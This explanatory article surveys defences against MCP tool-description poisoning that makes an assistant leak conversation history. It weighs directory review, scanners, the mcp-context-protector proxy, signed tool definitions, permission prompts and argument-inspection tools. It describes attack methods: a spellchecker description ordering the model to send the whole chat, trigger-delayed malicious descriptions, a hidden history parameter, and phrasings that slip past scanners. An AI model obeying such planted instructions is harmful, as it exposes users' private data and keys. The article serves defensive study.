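4. Disable servers you don't need, avoid approving commands automatically, and review the model's proposed actions from time to time.

Trail of Bits had given this list almost word for word in its first post. Most of it is about tool descriptions. Only the last recommendation and the mention of invocation patterns deal with the tool call that sends the conversation out.

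### Before installation

Reading the tool descriptions would stop Hoodlet's spellchecker, whose description contains an order in capital letters to send the entire conversation. It wouldn't stop the `productivity-suite` server, whose descriptions are harmless until after the third tool call. A reader could easily miss Pearcy's attack, because the only sign of it is a parameter name.

Many users will rely on whoever runs a directory to vet the servers in it. Anthropic's directory policy bars software from collecting conversation data it doesn't need, "even for logging purposes", and from extracting Claude's chat history. It also requires tool descriptions to match what the tool does and bans hidden instructions in them. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are more specific about inputs. A tool may not request the full conversation history, raw transcripts or lists of earlier turns, and a server may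 not reconstruct the chat log. Tool descriptions may not direct unauthorized data transfers.

Hoodlet's spellchecker breaks several rules in both directories. OpenAI's rules also cover Pearcy's `conversation_history` parameter, even though it comes with no instruction to the model.

Reviewers can enforce these rules on anything they can read or test, including the description, the schema and the tool's response to sample data. They can't see what a remote server does with the text it receives. An honest spellchecker and a malicious one can also have identical schemas, because any spellchecker needs a free-text field.

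Anthropic also reviews some servers more thoroughly than others. According to its developer checklist, it scans each submitted server automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers run a functional test of every tool only for the "Verified" label, which Anthropic considers for listings it flags as highly useful. Anthropic promises ongoing reviews in its policy, which matter because the operator of a remote server can change a tool description after the first review.

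None of this applies to servers that users install outside a directory. Anthropic tells developers to test their server as a custom connector before they submit it, so a server can run in Claude without any review. The attacker behind `productivity-suite` bypassed the directories by proposing the server directly to software projects on GitHub.

Users can run a scanner themselves. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences sit, describes Invariant Labs' mcp-scan as a tool that checks configurations and tool descriptions for prompt injection before anything runs. Shaikh and Montaruli tested their own, much simpler scanner, which flags instructions that name a tool or web address, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, including 6 that legitimately mentioned another tool.

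This scanner would flag Hoodlet's description, which is more than three times the length limit. But most of that length is repetition, and an attacker could ask for the whole conversation "for compliance" in two sentences, without naming another tool or an address. Some scenarios got past the scanner by phrasing the instruction as a policy statement.

### When the host loads the description

On 28 July 2025, Trail of Bits released a beta version of mcp-context-protector, a free program that puts its second and third recommendations into practice. It is a proxy: the host connects to it, and it connects to the real server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* and the project's documentation, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, describe how it works:

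1. When the user adds a new server, the proxy blocks all its tools and keeps their descriptions from the host.
2. The user opens a separate command-line program that displays the server's general instructions, its tool descriptions and its parameter descriptions. The program makes terminal escape codes visible, so they can't hide text. The user can also ask a guardrail for its verdict.
3. If the user approves, the proxy saves the configuration and lets the host use the tools.
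4. The proxy checks the configuration again at every new connection and whenever the server announces a change to its tools. It blocks any tool that is new or has a different description or parameters. If the server's general instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server.
5. If the user has set up a guardrail, it scans everything the tools return. The proxy quarantines suspicious responses until the user has reviewed them.

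If Maya had added the spellchecker through this proxy, the proxy would have withheld Hoodlet's instruction from the model until she approved it. That is a real improvement on a host that loads descriptions as soon as it connects. If she had read the description at that point, the attack would have ended.

If she approved it without reading, though, the proxy would save the malicious description as the trusted version. When she said "thank you", the model would call the spellchecker and the proxy would pass her conversation to the server. The server would reply that it had found no errors, which would give the guardrail nothing to quarantine. Scanning responses could still limit further damage, since Hoodlet's description also tells the model to obey whatever the tool returns.

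The proxy works better against a server that starts out harmless and changes its descriptions later. If `productivity-suite` did this after Maya had approved the original descriptions, the proxy would show her that they had changed, and she would have to approve the new ones.

Trail of Bits recommends guardrail scanning and trust on first use to mitigate conversation history theft. Both can keep the planted instruction away from the model, but neither inspects the arguments the model sends out.

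The proxy can inspect the arguments of tool calls, because every call to the server passes through it. However, it can't compare them with the conversation, since MCP keeps the full history with the host. This also means it can't use the check in LlamaFirewall, a guardrail toolkit from Meta, that reads an agent's whole message history for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's goals. Trail of Bits acknowledged that it had shown how to get the history out of a model, but declined to do so here because it thinks one security control shouldn't breach another. It advises anyone who needs such a check to build it into the host.

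The other limitation Trail of Bits discussed is fatigue. Some vendors update their servers often, and each change to a tool's description means another review. People may start to miss signs of an attack, or stop using the proxy. For servers that change often, the firm suggests that an organization's security engineers review the changes centrally.

#### Why not scan once, or require signatures?

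Trail of Bits preferred a proxy to an install-time scanner because a scanner might catch a malicious first version but would miss malicious changes in a later update. Mcp-scan has a proxy mode that avoids this problem, but at the time users had to start it as a separate process, whereas mcp-context-protector stays in place once configured. Trail of Bits also didn't want to rely on registries, which have no standard process for reviewing code.

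*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which the provider cryptographically signs each tool definition and gives it a version number. The host checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. Any change requires a new signed version, which the user has to approve. If a provider is compromised, the service that issued its credentials can revoke them.

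A signature proves who supplied a description and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the description is harmless. The spellchecker's author could therefore sign Hoodlet's text and pass the check. Bhatt and colleagues say that their system counters "tool poisoning", but they use the term for a malicious tool that impersonates a legitimate one, while Invariant Labs gave the name to a different attack. Signatures would stop someone from passing off a fake as a well-known company's spellchecker, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who publishes a malicious tool under a new name.

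Trail of Bits thought ETDI could become a robust solution if enough developers adopted it, but objected that server developers and host makers would both have to change how they work and would need a system for managing keys. The proxy requires no changes to either the server or the host.

MCP has been slow to adopt signed or pinned tool definitions. A proposal for servers to publish a digest, or fingerprint, of every tool was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). In late November, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals had no title about signing or pinning tool definitions.

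### When the model calls the tool

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem of tool descriptions that change to the maintainers of MCP's official software kit, who rejected the report and replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls". This is a reasonable place to defend against conversation theft, but it is difficult to get a person or a program to do the reviewing.

The Model Context Protocol's specification of 28 July 2026 keeps the earlier advice that users should see a tool's inputs before the host sends them. The advice is a "should", not a "must", so a host can ignore it and still comply. If Maya's host followed it, she would see her database key and twelve customers' email addresses in a request to check spelling, which she could recognise as odd without knowing anything about prompt injection.

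But the user might never see a confirmation dialog. According to Anthropic's checklist, tools marked as read-only can run in Claude without confirmation for each call, while tools marked as destructive always prompt. The marking depends on whether a tool changes anything, not on how much data it receives. A spellchecker changes nothing, so even a malicious one could truthfully carry the read-only label. The specification requires clients to distrust such labels from untrusted servers, but the host still has to decide which servers to trust.

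Users also turn dialogs off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people who use AI agents and found that only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is small and came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, but incident reports are consistent with this finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31.

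"Always Allow" helps an attacker who uses a trigger phrase. Maya might check the first few calls, see only the sentences she wanted corrected, and allow the tool permanently. Her approval would then cover the later call that sends her whole conversation.

*Options, Not Clicks* tested a narrower permission that covers only calls within a stated boundary. Participants chose "Always Allow" with such a boundary 3.5 times as often as they chose the unrestricted version in the ordinary system. For a spellchecker, a useful boundary might be "text from my latest message". The study did not test this case, as its tasks involved files, terminals and communication tools.

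Even careful users may struggle to check a tool call with long arguments. The stolen conversation could run to many pages, and Invariant Labs' attacks exploited dialogs that hid part of the input. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A short warning such as "this call includes 14 earlier messages and data from your order server" would be more useful against this attack than the full text.

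#### Checking the arguments automatically

Automated checks avoid the fatigue people feel when reading tool-call arguments. Trail of Bits suggests that developers could add data-loss prevention to its proxy. Such software looks for sensitive data in outgoing traffic, often by matching patterns like the format of a key or card number. It would probably catch Maya's database key if the key had a recognizable format, but it would be much less likely to catch a product plan or an account of someone's illness, which have no fixed format.

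The host could do better because it has both the tool call's argument and the conversation. It could check whether a call to one server repeats long passages from earlier messages or from another server's output. An attacker could get around a simple comparison by telling the model to paraphrase or encode the text, though this would make the planted instruction longer and stranger.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) intercepts each tool call and splits its arguments into separate values. It estimates where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the receiving tool should have it. It then uses fixed rules to decide whether to send the value, hold it until the user agrees, or remove it.

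Fu and Fu tested ArguShield with tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers. Without protection, the agent silently sent 84% of the values it should have withheld or asked about. With ArguShield, this fell to 3%, and the agent still completed every task. In a larger test with 120 invented tasks, the rate fell from 84% to 9% on standard tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk ones.

These are good results, but Fu and Fu studied models that share too much by accident and did not include a malicious server. ArguShield judges what a tool needs partly from its schema and stated purpose, both of which an attacker writes. It also makes one decision per value, so a stolen conversation sent as a single long string can get only one decision. Most of the remaining leaks were of less sensitive material. On standard tasks, ArguShield let through 55% of the preferences, scheduling information and contextual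 details it should have stopped, compared with 2% of medical, financial and similarly sensitive data. Much of an ordinary conversation is contextual detail. The tests also used simulated users, and real users might approve whatever ArguShield holds back.

Telling the model to protect privacy is simpler but less dependable. In Fu and Fu's tests, such instructions reduced leaks at least as much as ArguShield in nearly every case, but the models completed far fewer tasks, only 48% in the worst case. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found a weaker effect on 20 realistic tasks. A privacy instruction reduced the share of GPT-4o's calls that included unnecessary personal data from 81.5% to 36%, and Llama barely improved.

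An attacker can also counter such an instruction. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong and Wang (2026) gave Claude and DeepSeek models text that presented private data as a procedural requirement, much like Hoodlet's story about audits. Across different levels of pressure and privacy policy, disclosure rates ranged from 21% to 75% of sessions, depending on the model. Stronger privacy policies lowered the overall rate but didn't reliably prevent disclosure. Dong and Wang concluded that a call's arguments should be inspected before it runs, taking into account their purpose and destination.

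#### The NSA's advice

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026, covers both malicious tool descriptions and outgoing data. It cites Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration as a case where malicious descriptions manipulated the client, and warns that a server the user already trusts can often change without new approval. For outgoing data, it recommends a filtering proxy or data-loss prevention software that restricts which outside addresses MCP components can reach.

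An address filter would stop a local server like Pearcy's from sending the history to an unfamiliar site. It wouldn't stop a remote spellchecker that Maya's company has allowed, because the stolen conversation goes to the same address as an ordinary spelling check. To catch this theft, the filter would have to examine the content.

The NSA also recommends checking parameters for excessive size. This is sensible for a weather tool that expects a city name, but harder to apply to a spellchecker, which normally receives long text. The NSA considers MCP-aware security proxies, which include mcp-context-protector, limited and still maturing.

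Finally, it advises organizations to log every tool call with its exact parameters. A log can't undo the theft, but Maya's company could use it to identify which keys to replace and which customers to warn. The log would also contain a copy of everything the attacker took, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the conversations.
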